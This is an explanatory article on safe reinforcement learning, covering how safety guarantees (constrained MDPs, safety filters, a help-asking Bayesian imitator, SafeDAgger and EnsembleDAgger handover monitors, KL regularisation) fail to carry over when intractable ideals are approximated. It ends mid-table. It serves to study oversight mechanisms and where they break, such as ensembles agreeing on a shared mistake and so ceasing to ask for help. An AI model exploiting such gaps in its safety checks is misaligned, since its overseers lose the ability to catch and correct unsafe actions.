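# Intractable ideal objectives in safe reinforcement learning and what happens to their guarantees when they are approximated

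## What a safety guarantee says and how it can fail to carry over

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that brings in more reward. Engineers have applied it to robots, data-centre cooling, healthcare and the fine-tuning of large language models. But learning by trial and error is dangerous when errors can cause crashes, so since at least the 1990s researchers have looked for ways to keep an agent within limits while it learns, or at least once it has finished. This field is called safe reinforcement learning.

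Some safe reinforcement learning methods come with a guarantee, which is a proof that the agent's behaviour will meet a stated safety condition if certain premises hold. The proof covers one exact algorithm or objective, called the ideal procedure. Very often nobody can run the ideal procedure at a useful scale, so people run a practical method that resembles it. The proof does not automatically extend to this substitute, which sometimes keeps part of the safety and sometimes none of it.

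### A robot in a corridor

The usual model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

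A robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. Cell 0 is a pit, and cell 1 is a slope so steep that the robot slides from it into the pit whatever it does. Cell 2 holds a parcel worth 10 points, and cell 4 holds one worth 4 points. The robot starts in cell 3, and a trip ends when it reaches a parcel or falls into the pit. From cell 3 it can walk right and take the small parcel. It can creep left, which always gets it to the large parcel but uses 3 points' worth of battery. It can also dash left, stopping at cell 2 with probability 0.9 and skidding on to cell 1 with probability 0.1.

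A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Only cell 3 offers a choice, so a policy for the corridor consists of the probabilities of walking right, creeping and dashing there. The trips are short enough that we can ignore discounting. Walking right earns 4 points, creeping earns 7, and dashing earns 9 on average, so an agent that learns from reward alone will learn to dash and will fall on a tenth of its trips.

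One remedy is to penalize falling, but then someone has to choose the size of the penalty. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to squat and found that ordinary training with a well-chosen penalty did about as well as their constrained method. But the right penalty varied greatly with the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

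A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the danger in a separate account. It adds a cost c to the reward r, and a limit d, and asks for the policy π that makes

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] as large as possible, subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where E stands for the average over everything that chance might do, γ is the discount factor, and sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t. Let a fall cost 1 and set the limit at 0.05. The robot may then dash on half its trips at most, and the best it can do is toss a coin between dashing and creeping, which earns 8 points at an expected cost of exactly 0.05. If its designers forbid coin tosses, it has to creep every time and earns 7.

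A CMDP is not hard to solve when the model is known and small. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that one can treat how often the agent is in each state taking each action as the unknowns. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of those frequencies, so the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software handles well. The difficulty comes from large or unknown worlds and from stricter ideas of what counts as safe.

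### How much a safety condition demands

A limit on expected cost is a fairly weak condition. The coin-tossing robot falls about fifty times in a thousand trips without breaking its limit. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a CMDP can permit rare catastrophes as long as the average cost stays low. The average also doesn't show how the harm is spread. If the pit were a puddle in which every step costs 1, a policy that spends one step in the water on 5% of trips would have the same expected cost as a policy that gets stuck there for ten steps on 0.5% of trips.

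*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, distinguishes seven common formulations. Some limit expected cost. Chance constraints limit the probability that anything unsafe happens at any point in an episode. Almost-sure constraints require the total cost to stay under its limit with probability 1, and the strictest constraints apply that requirement to every step. A corridor robot that must avoid the pit with certainty can never dash, so its reward drops from 8 to 7. The survey notes that greater safety usually means less reward.

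A policy that keeps the expected number of unsafe steps below 0.05 also keeps the probability of at least one unsafe step below 0.05, because the expected number can never be smaller than the probability. The reverse does not hold. In the puddle example, the robot that gets stuck has a 0.5% chance of getting wet, but its expected number of unsafe steps is ten times as high.

It also matters whether a guarantee covers training or only the final policy. A robot that falls forty times while learning and never afterwards satisfies a condition on its final policy, but that condition does not prevent damage during training. In the survey's table, the algorithms with proofs of safety during training mostly use limits on each step. The table lists many of the popular algorithms for expected cost, including constrained policy optimisation, with no safety guarantee for either stage.

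### Learning what the world is like

So far we have assumed that the robot's designers know how often a dash skids, but usually nobody knows this. A Bayesian learner handles the uncertainty by keeping several hypotheses about the world, each with a weight. After every observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis had assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The resulting weights are the posterior.

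Suppose the floor is either damp or icy, and the learner starts with a weight of 1/2 on each. A dash skids with probability 1/10 on a damp floor and 1/2 on an icy one. The robot dashes once and skids. Multiplying each weight by the probability of a skid gives 1/2 × 1/10 = 0.05 for damp and 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 for icy, so the posterior is 1/6 damp and 5/6 icy.

Many proofs about such learners assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the hypotheses. (For an imitator that asks for help when its hypotheses disagree, the person it imitates has to be among them.) This assumption can easily fail. If one dash in five skids on the real floor, neither hypothesis is right, but over many dashes nearly all the posterior weight still moves to "damp", which fits the data better. A robot that then dashes on half its trips has a calculated cost of 0.05 and a real cost of 0.10. More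 data will not help, because it only pushes the weight on "damp" closer to 1.

"Fits less badly" has an exact meaning. The KL divergence between two probability distributions P and Q is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

the average, over outcomes x drawn from P, of how much more probable P made them than Q did. It is zero when the two agree. In the long run the posterior gathers on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth, and that figure is 0.04 for the damp floor and 0.19 for the icy one.

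KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. With P icy and Q damp, it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.51. With P damp and Q icy, it is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.37. The gap can be much wider, as it is between the damp floor and a floor where skids never happen. The divergence is 0.11 when P is the floor without skids, but infinite when P is the damp floor, because Q then gives zero probability to skids, which do happen under P.

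### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee for the corridor might be that if the robot starts in cell 3 and a dash skids at most one time in ten, then the robot falls on at most 5% of trips when it follows the policy that solves the CMDP. The safety condition is the 5% limit on falls, the premises are the starting cell and the skid rate, and the policy is what someone has to compute. A designer can lose the guarantee by settling for a weaker condition than the one that matters, running the robot on a slicker floor, or using a policy that doesn't solve the CMDP.

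Some published theorems assume that the object to be computed already exists, and this assumption is easy to overlook. Oh and colleagues study a "perfect safety filter", which overrides an agent's action exactly when the action could take the agent out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe indefinitely. They prove that an agent trained behind such a filter never fails during training and can eventually perform as well as the best safe policy. They assume a safe start, unchanging dynamics, bounded rewards, some technical conditions, and that the filter exists. Most of these assumptions are mild, and all the difficulty lies in obtaining the filter.

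### Why an ideal can be out of reach

Some ideal procedures are impossible for any computer to carry out, however long it runs. The standard example is Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives shorter programs more initial weight. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), its beliefs converge on the truth whenever the data come from any computable source, which is a very broad realizability premise. But computing the weights requires knowing what every possible program will eventually output, which no algorithm can determine in general.

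*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes approximations that reach the right probability in the limit but need not get closer at each step. Anyone who stops after a finite time therefore has no general way to tell how far off the approximation is. AIXI, an agent that plans using Solomonoff's predictor, lacks even this kind of approximation by default. The 2015 paper obtains one only by settling for a slightly suboptimal agent.

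Other ideals are computable but NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying all the groups. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Whether any such method exists is the P versus NP question, which is still open, and Fortnow bets that none does.

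NP-hardness concerns worst cases. If P and NP differ, as Fortnow believes, every exact method for an NP-hard problem is slow on some inputs, but those inputs may not come up in practice. Computational Complexity also notes that existing solvers could work fine on the problems people care about even if P and NP differ.

The corridor's ban on coin tosses is an example of this. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, notes that optimal randomised policies under expected-cost limits can be computed efficiently, but finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard. The hardness holds for expected-cost, chance and almost-sure limits, and for "anytime" limits, under which the running total may never exceed the budget. The search is trivial when only one cell offers a choice, but a corridor with thirty cells and two actions in each has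 more than a billion deterministic policies.

High-dimensional states are another obstacle to computing a safe set exactly. The typical method lays a grid over the possible states and checks every point. At 100 values per coordinate, a state with two coordinates needs 10,000 points and a state with six needs a trillion. Oh and colleagues put this method's practical limit at six continuous dimensions, but the benchmark tasks they wanted to solve have more than forty. Unlike NP-hardness, this limit comes from the method rather than the problem, so a better method might avoid it.

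Finally, a procedure may take little compute but depend on a number that nobody knows. Safe Bayesian optimisation tunes a machine by trying settings one at a time, using only those whose predicted performance clears a safety threshold by a margin for uncertainty. In the SafeOpt family of algorithms, the right margin depends on an upper bound on the "RKHS norm" of the unknown performance function, roughly a measure of how sharply the function can bend. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) finds no way at present to derive that bound from reasonable prior knowledge in cases of practical interest. The algorithm tries unsafe settings if the guessed bound is too low, and explores nothing if it is far too high.

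Users have tended to choose a rule-of-thumb margin instead, and then "all theoretical safety guarantees are lost" (*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, 2025). Switching to a cap on how fast the function can change does not obviously help. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) judges this constant similarly hard to estimate, and instead over-estimates the norm and proves safety for the resulting algorithm.

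A guarantee can also fail to carry over because training uses too little data. The safety theorem of Mestres and colleagues requires a minimum number of practice episodes before each policy update. That minimum grows with the number of adjustable parameters and with the inverse square of the tolerated sampling error. For a network of 100,000 parameters, an error of 0.01, a failure chance of one in 100,000 per update and estimates that stay between −1 and 1, the formula gives about 49 billion episodes per update. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not meet the requirement.

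### Substitutes that are too strict and substitutes that are too loose

The corridor's safe set contains the cells from which the robot can finish its trip with no risk of the pit. The computation starts with every cell except the pit and repeatedly removes any cell from which every action might lead outside the set. The first pass removes cell 1. The second removes nothing, because cells 2 and 4 end the trip and the robot can creep or walk right from cell 3. This leaves cells 2, 3 and 4. A filter built on this set blocks the dash, which might end in cell 1, and lets the robot creep.

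Now suppose that the exact computation is unaffordable and somebody supplies an approximate set.

| | Cell 0 (pit) | Cell 1 (slope) | Cell 2 (10 points) | Cell 3 (start) | Cell 4 (4 points) | Best policy allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact set | no | no | safe | safe | safe | creep: 7 points, no falls |
| Too small | no | no | no | safe | safe | walk right: 4 points, no falls |
| Too large | no | safe | safe | safe | safe | dash: 9 points, falls on 10% of trips |

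With the set that is too small, the robot earns 3 fewer points but is no less safe. This set is a conservative approximation, a substitute that allows only behaviour that is also safe under the ideal. Wachi and colleagues define the term similarly, requiring every policy that satisfies the substitute constraint to satisfy the original too. The set that is too large might come from a neural network that has misclassified one cell. This set is a heuristic approximation, meaning that it has no proved relation to the ideal's safety condition. Heuristic approximations may well turn out to be safe, but there is no proof that they are. The set that is too large looks like the best of the three if they are compared only by reward.

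Both kinds appear in the experiments of Oh and colleagues with a simulated car. One filter relied on a learned estimate of which states are safe, and the car committed some violations during training, though fewer than with the unfiltered methods tested. Another filter allowed an action only if a simulation showed that the car could still stop afterwards. This second filter also used a learned fallback, but it checked the result each time, and the car committed no violations.

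Whether a safety guarantee carries over can depend on which quantity one approximates. For a single expected-cost, almost-sure or anytime limit, McMahan gets around NP-hardness conservatively, by accepting slightly less than the optimal reward while still respecting the limit. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is not conservative, because it keeps the reward and lets the policy exceed its budget by a small amount ε. A designer could make the second method conservative by lowering the budget by ε beforehand, if any policy can meet the lower budget.

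"Conservative" always means conservative relative to a model. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) surveys methods that may reject safe actions but never approve an unsafe one. These methods apply only when there is a model that covers everything relevant the real system might do. If the corridor's slope actually reaches cell 2, even the exact computation above gives a set that is too large.

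### Lost guarantees and vacuous ones

The robot with the too-large set has lost its guarantee because it doesn't satisfy the theorem's premises, so the theorem implies nothing about how often it falls. A guarantee can also still hold but be useless. Suppose the robot's chance of falling is provably at most 1% per trip. Adding this bound over a hundred trips shows only that the chance of at least one fall is at most 100%. Such a bound is called vacuous because it is true but rules nothing out.

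More data or a sharper calculation can tighten a vacuous bound. For example, if the hundred trips are independent, the chance of at least one fall is at most about 63%. A lost guarantee needs a new proof, or a certificate obtained by testing or verifying the finished policy. Certificates can be loose as well. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) uses upper and lower bounds on the probability of a violation, at a confidence the user chooses, and stresses that their usefulness depends on how tight they are. Ten test trips without a fall show, at 95% confidence, only that the robot falls on less than about 26% of trips. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 trips without a fall.

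A small practical change can make a bound vacuous. Mestres and colleagues choose their cost so that a limit on its expected total also keeps the probability of any violation during an episode below a chosen δ. Without discounting, this works exactly. They found that discounting trained better policies, but it also makes late violations count for less. The proved limit then rises from δ to δ times a factor that grows with the length of the episode. For their 500-step humanoid episodes, a common discount of 0.99 would make the factor about 30, turning a δ of 5% into a limit of 150%. Dividing the allowance in the cost by the same factor restores the original guarantee but makes the constraint about 30 times as tight.

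## An imitator that asks for help when its hypotheses disagree

One way to make an agent behave safely is to have it copy someone who already does. An imitation learner watches a demonstrator, usually a person, and tries to choose each action with the same probability as the demonstrator. Nobody has to specify a reward or a cost limit. If the copy is good enough, accidents that the demonstrator would almost never cause should stay rare when the agent takes over.

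*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves a guarantee for an imitator that keeps many hypotheses about the demonstrator. The imitator acts on its own only to the extent that the plausible hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks the demonstrator to choose. The proof covers environments that never reset, which earlier theory did not. But the exact procedure needs far too much computation to run with a human demonstrator, and the methods engineers use in practice omit the step on which the proof depends.

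### How copying errors compound

The simplest imitation method, behaviour cloning, records what the demonstrator does and trains a classifier to predict the action from the situation. Suppose the classifier gets a fraction ε of these predictions wrong. One wrong action can put the learner in a situation that the demonstrator never got into, where the recordings are no help, so further mistakes become more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting bound grows with the square of the length of the task. If a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and C is the expected total cost, then

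C(learner) ≤ C(demonstrator) + T²ε.

With an error rate of one in a thousand and a task of 1,000 steps, the bound on the extra cost is 1,000. That is the most a 1,000-step task can cost, so the bound is vacuous.

This growth does occur in the worst case. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a formula for the expected number of mistakes made by a learner that predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous output. With the same numbers, the learner makes about 284 mistakes on average, compared with one if it always saw the correct previous item.

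Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", which collects the demonstrator's advice on the learner's own mistakes. In each round the current policy runs for T steps, and the demonstrator labels every situation it reached with the right action. These labels join all the earlier data, and a new policy trains on the whole collection. After enough rounds, one of the policies satisfies

C(learner) ≤ C(demonstrator) + uTε + a constant.

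Here ε is the lowest error rate that any available policy achieves on the situations reached during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the mistake is a car drifting a little within its lane, u is small and the bound grows linearly with T. If the mistake is a crash, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again.

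Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. Cloning didn't improve with extra laps of human driving, because the laps were all alike and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. It fell off during earlier rounds, and each time the game put it back in the middle of the track. The theory also relies on resets, since every round begins with fresh T-step runs, and it doesn't bound the damage done before the good policy appears.

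The quadratic bound depends partly on how the classifier learns. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a policy for giving low probability to what the demonstrator did. They proved that the number of recordings it needs grows only linearly with the length of the task if the demonstrator never randomises, follows the same rule at every step and is among the candidate policies. Interactive methods such as DAgger cannot improve on this without further assumptions about the candidates. If the demonstrator randomises, the growth can again be quadratic. All these results assume many recordings of the same task, each from a fresh start.

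### Acting only where the hypotheses agree

Cohen and colleagues do not assume that the environment restarts. In their example, a driving agent's world restarts if the agent gets a new car after every crash, but not if it has only one car. Their imitator goes through a single unbroken history, in which the environment and the demonstrator may behave randomly and may depend on everything that has happened so far. The main assumption about the demonstrator is realizability, which means that the list of hypotheses, which may be infinite, gives the demonstrator's policy, πᵈ, a prior weight w(πᵈ) above zero.

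At every step the imitator does the following:

1. It works out the posterior weight of each hypothesis from the demonstrator's past choices. Actions that the imitator chose itself do not count as evidence.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps a "top set". A hypothesis gets in if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The designer chooses α, and a smaller α lets in more hypotheses.
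3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives to that action, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities add up to less than 1 whenever the hypotheses differ. With the leftover probability, θ, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose a human operator has been steering the corridor robot, and the imitator has three hypotheses about what the operator does in cell 3.

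| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Walk right | Creep | Dash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With α at 0.1, the top set includes A and B but not C, because C's weight is less than a tenth of the total. The imitator therefore walks right with probability 0.2, creeps with probability 0.5, never dashes on its own, and asks for help with probability 0.3. Lowering α to 0.01 adds C to the top set and raises the probability of asking to 0.4. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the three hypotheses and dash on 1.5% of trips because of a hypothesis that is probably false.

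### The theorems

The first theorem limits how often the imitator asks. If θₜ is the chance of asking at step t and |A| is the number of available actions, then

E[Σ θₜ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w(πᵈ) + 12),

where the sum runs over all time. An infinite sum can only stay finite if its terms shrink, so the imitator asks less and less often. It need not ever stop. A chance of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the theorem, and would mean about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

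The proof works because disagreement leads to questions and the answers reduce disagreement. Cohen and colleagues first bound the squared errors of the top hypotheses when every observation is informative. The imitator learns only when it asks, which happens with probability θ, and this adds the third factor of θ. Without a limit on how often the imitator asks, the other theorems would be uninteresting, because an imitator that always asked would match the demonstrator perfectly and save no work.

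Theorem 2 concerns the chance that the true hypothesis stays in the top set for ever:

P(πᵈ is in the top set at every step) ≥ 1 − α/w(πᵈ).

The proof uses the inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior weight, which starts at 1/w(πᵈ) and does not increase on average when the demonstrator answers. Because this inverse is also positive, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w(πᵈ). As long as it stays below 1/α, the true hypothesis has a weight above α, which is enough to put it in the top set. The designer should therefore set α well below w(πᵈ) to keep the probability of losing this guarantee small.

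The safety result, Theorem 5, rests on a simple inequality. While the true hypothesis is in the top set, the lowest probability in the set cannot be higher than the true one, so for every action a,

(probability that the imitator takes a on its own) ≤ πᵈ(a).

When the imitator asks for help, the demonstrator chooses, which adds θ × πᵈ(a) to the probability of action a. Any action is therefore at most (1 + θ) times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. If hypothesis A is true in the corridor and α is 0.1, the robot walks right with probability 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.26, exactly 1.3 times the operator's 0.2, and the probability of a dash stays at zero.

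Over t steps these factors multiply. Theorem 1 keeps them close to 1 on average in the long run, but a bad event might occur mainly in the unusual histories where the imitator asks a great deal. Allowing for this makes the final bound much weaker. Let p be the probability of a bad event in the first t steps when the demonstrator does everything, and let s be the right-hand side of Theorem 1. If the imitator acts instead, the probability that the event happens while the true hypothesis stays in the top set is at most

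t²s / [ln(t²s/27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s/p)^(1/3)/3)]³.

The theorem also requires the environment and the demonstrator to respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. The bound approaches zero as p does, but very slowly, because making p a billion times smaller adds only about 20 to the logarithm in the denominator.

### A travel agency with half a million hypotheses

Cohen and colleagues tried the exact algorithm on a toy problem. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and handles three clients. For each restaurant request, she answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants a "yes" to each question with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 hypotheses about the demonstrator. Clients quit once the recommendations they have received are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of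 preferences than under their own, so a client who always wants a star quits at the first restaurant without one.

In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Client requests arrive on three-eighths of the steps, so the demonstrator handled about 4% of them.

The imitator was still cautious after 1,000 steps. Its leading hypothesis about the second client gave one combination of answers a probability of 0.22, but the imitator chose that combination on its own with probability 0.11, because a rival hypothesis with a weight of about one in four million remained in the top set.

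To apply the theorems to these numbers, we also need the prior, and the published posterior weights fit a uniform one. After the demonstrator had answered 44 of the second client's requests and said "yes" to a star every time, the weight on "2/3" was (2/3)⁴⁴ times the weight on "1", as it would be if the two had started equal. A uniform prior gives w(πᵈ) = 1/531,441. There are 17 actions, made up of the 16 combinations of answers and doing nothing.

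Theorem 1 then bounds the sum of θ³ by

17 × 10⁴² × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2 × 10⁵⁰.

But θ is never more than 1, so its sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768 anyway. The bound is therefore vacuous, even though every premise holds and the computer ran the exact ideal procedure. Theorem 2 gives a much more useful upper bound of 5 in a billion on the chance that the true hypothesis ever drops out of the top set.

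A larger α would tighten the first bound and loosen the second, but no choice makes both useful:

| α | Chance of losing the true hypothesis, at most | Bound on the sum of θ³ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.0000005% | 2 × 10⁵⁰ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.005% | 2 × 10³⁸ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 5% | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| 1/531,441 | 100% | 3 × 10²⁵ |

Theorem 5 has the same problem. With α at 10⁻¹⁴, it constrains only events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about e to the power of −6 × 10¹⁹. A cruder argument gives a tighter bound here. Each factor 1 + θ is at most 2, so 32,768 steps can multiply a probability by at most 2³²⁷⁶⁸, or about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴. This bound is still too weak to constrain ordinary rare events, such as a client quitting through bad luck.

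It does help with things that the demonstrator would never do, since any multiple of zero is zero. The demonstrator never sends the star-loving client to a restaurant without a star, so the imitator never does either, apart from the 5-in-a-billion chance that it loses the true hypothesis. This strong guarantee requires only Theorem 2 and the inequality for a single step.

### Why the exact procedure is out of reach

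The toy problem is easy because its posterior splits into twelve independent parts, one for each question and client, with three weights in each. A posterior over models of a human demonstrator would not split this way. Cohen and colleagues suggest using all programs that run in linear time as a very general list of hypotheses, with a prior weight that halves for every extra bit of length. This makes the imitator computable, unlike Solomonoff induction, but there are more than 10³⁰ programs of just 100 bits, the length of about a dozen characters of text.

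The bound on the number of questions worsens at a similar pace. Because α must stay below w(πᵈ), the bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w(πᵈ). Each extra bit in the program that describes the demonstrator halves the prior weight, which multiplies the bound by about 16. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and do not know whether a better rate is possible.

Choosing α is also hard, because it requires estimating the prior weight of a policy that nobody knows. If α is too large, the imitator may discard the true hypothesis. If it is too small, the imitator may ask for help far more than it needs to, and each tenfold reduction multiplies the bound by 1,000. The paper gives no general advice on choosing α, but it does suggest letting the demonstrator act alone for a while and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. That works well if the hypotheses make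 different predictions early on. When half of them confidently predict one action and half another, a single observation nearly doubles the weight of the truth. But if each false hypothesis differs from the truth at only one moment, that weight rises slowly as observations rule out the false hypotheses one by one.

Realizability may be the hardest premise to meet, since a person will not exactly match any program on the list. Cohen and colleagues accept that it is infeasible in many settings. They think it plausible that the imitator would still avoid a bad event if the closest available hypothesis makes that event unlikely, but they have not proved this.

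### Letting networks decide when to hand over

Several years before this theory appeared, engineers were building imitators that hand back control. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which uses two neural networks. One steers a car from camera images. The other, called the safety policy, hands control to a reference driver when it predicts that the first network's steering differs from that driver's by more than a fixed threshold.

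The SafeDAgger experiments used a racing simulator, with a rule-based program as the reference driver. On three tracks kept for testing, a car trained only by cloning drove perfectly with the safety policy switched on, which put the reference driver in control about 7% of the time on empty tracks and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the steering network drove perfectly by itself.

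Zhang and Cho write that their method inherits much of DAgger's theory if the threshold rises gradually. But once the threshold exceeds every possible error, the safety policy never intervenes and the method is just DAgger. So the proof they borrow applies when the safety policy is off, and even then it concerns the average cost of the final policy. They kept the threshold fixed in their experiments because they found no need to raise it.

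The safety policy does not measure danger directly either. Its training labels compare steering angles but not braking. It also takes its input from the internal features of the steering network, so both networks will miss a hazard that those features don't represent. The safety policy is therefore a heuristic approximation in the sense of the previous section, however well it did on the test tracks.

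*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) came closer to the idea of disagreeing hypotheses. It trains several networks on the same demonstrations and uses the variance of their proposed actions as a measure of doubt. The learner may act if this variance is below one threshold and the average proposed action is within another threshold of the expert's action. The second check requires an expert who is always available to say what they would do.

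To compare the two checks, they trained ten networks to balance a pendulum and set both checks to approve the same share of possible states. The doubt check approved states near those in the training data. The comparison with the expert also approved scattered and often dangerous states where the learner happened to agree with the expert by chance. A second test used five networks and a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah has no strict notion of safety, so they used the combined score of learner and expert as a proxy. For the same loss in that score, the doubt check produced better learners.

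Menda and colleagues intended the ensemble to approximate a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions but requires much more computation as datasets grow. They compared the two by eye on a single curve with eight data points, after rescaling each method's uncertainty to the same total. The comparison therefore tests where the ensemble is more or less uncertain, but not the overall size of its uncertainty, which the doubt threshold also depends on.

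The paper acknowledges the method's limits. The doubt check permits arbitrarily large errors in familiar states and "can still lead to unsafe states". It treats unfamiliar states as dangerous and familiar ones as safe, which is wrong when an expert must regularly pass close to a hazard. The paper also gives no method for choosing the thresholds, though it mentions later work that did so on real vehicles.

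Later methods have changed what triggers the handover. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) bases it on risk as well as novelty, within a budget. Cohen and colleagues describe a variant of SafeDAgger by Hoque and others that keeps asking until the predicted error falls below a second, lower threshold. This variant asks more questions in total but interrupts the demonstrator less often. *CubeDAgger* (2025) still uses EnsembleDAgger as its baseline and describes that method's two-threshold test as an assumption about when the situation is safe.

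### Where the proof breaks

Suppose a designer still uses the lowest probability for each action but replaces the top set with a few trained networks. The corridor's operator never dashes, but the recordings include nothing from cell 3, so the networks' predictions there are extrapolations. The lowest probabilities across the ensemble are 0.1 for walking right, 0.55 for creeping and 0.25 for dashing. Because the networks nearly agree, these add up to 0.9, and the robot dashes 25% of the time and asks for help only 10% of the time.

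The proof requires the robot's own probability of a dash to be no higher than the operator's, but here the robot's is 0.25 and the operator's is 0. The combined bound fails too, because 1.1 times zero is zero. A tenth of dashes end in the pit, so the robot falls on 2.5% of its trips, while the operator never falls. Theorem 5 doesn't limit this, because it only covers histories in which the true hypothesis stays in the top set.

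The inequality holds if, for every action, at least one network gives a probability no higher than the true demonstrator's, even if the demonstrator is not one of the networks. A varied ensemble might meet this condition for most actions. It will usually fail for actions that the demonstrator never takes, because the softmax, the standard output layer of a neural network, gives every action a probability above zero. A designer could round small probabilities down to zero, but would have to choose the cutoff without a theorem as a guide.

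Error correction is also weaker when none of the networks represents the true hypothesis. In the exact algorithm, the top set includes the true hypothesis, so a wrong hypothesis can't control the robot's behavior without their disagreement triggering questions. If all the networks share the same error, they agree, so the robot stops asking and gets no answers that would correct them. A drop in questions could then mean either that the robot has learned the task or that its networks have converged on the same mistake.

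EnsembleDAgger also drops the lowest-probability rule, because the learner takes the networks' average action. If four networks turn the wheel by 0.1 and a fifth, which matches the demonstrator exactly, keeps it straight, the average is 0.08 and the variance is 0.0016. With any doubt threshold above 0.0016, the doubt check allows this turn even though the true policy is in the ensemble, and only the comparison with the expert's own action can still stop it.

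Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) discuss this substitution in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* because they want to use the imitator as the base policy for a reinforcement learner. They think an ensemble may be a step in the right direction. But where catastrophes are possible, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers all the relevant modes of the posterior, meaning the distinct kinds of demonstrator that still fit the data. They call the exact imitator intractable and say that how to approximate it tractably is an open question.

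## Keeping a trained agent close to a learned model of trusted behaviour

An imitator only learns to do what its demonstrator does. To get better results than that, engineers can train an agent on a reward while penalising it for departing from a policy that people already trust. This is called KL regularisation. Ideally, training would find the policy π that makes

E[reward] − λ KL(π‖τ)

as large as possible, where τ is the trusted policy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A stricter version sets a budget and rules out any π whose divergence from τ exceeds it.

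The trusted policy τ is usually a person's, and nobody can look up the probability that a person would take each action in each situation. Developers of language models therefore measure divergence from a substitute called the base policy, which is a model trained to predict text that people wrote. They fine-tune a copy of this model on a reward and penalise the copy for diverging from the base policy. A guarantee about staying close to τ covers this method only if staying close to the base policy also keeps the agent close to τ, which it may not do.

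### What closeness to the trusted policy rules out

Suppose the trusted policy causes some bad event with probability p₀ and the trained agent causes it with probability p. Sorting all possible outcomes into "bad event" and "no bad event" discards detail, and discarding detail can never increase a KL divergence. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) writes the full divergence as a term for this two-way split plus terms for differences within each group, none of which can be negative. So

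p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − p₀)] ≤ KL(π‖τ).

Solving this for p gives the highest probability the agent can assign to the event without exceeding its budget. The divergence is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Budget for the whole episode | Trusted policy: one in a million | Trusted policy: one in a billion | Trusted policy: never |
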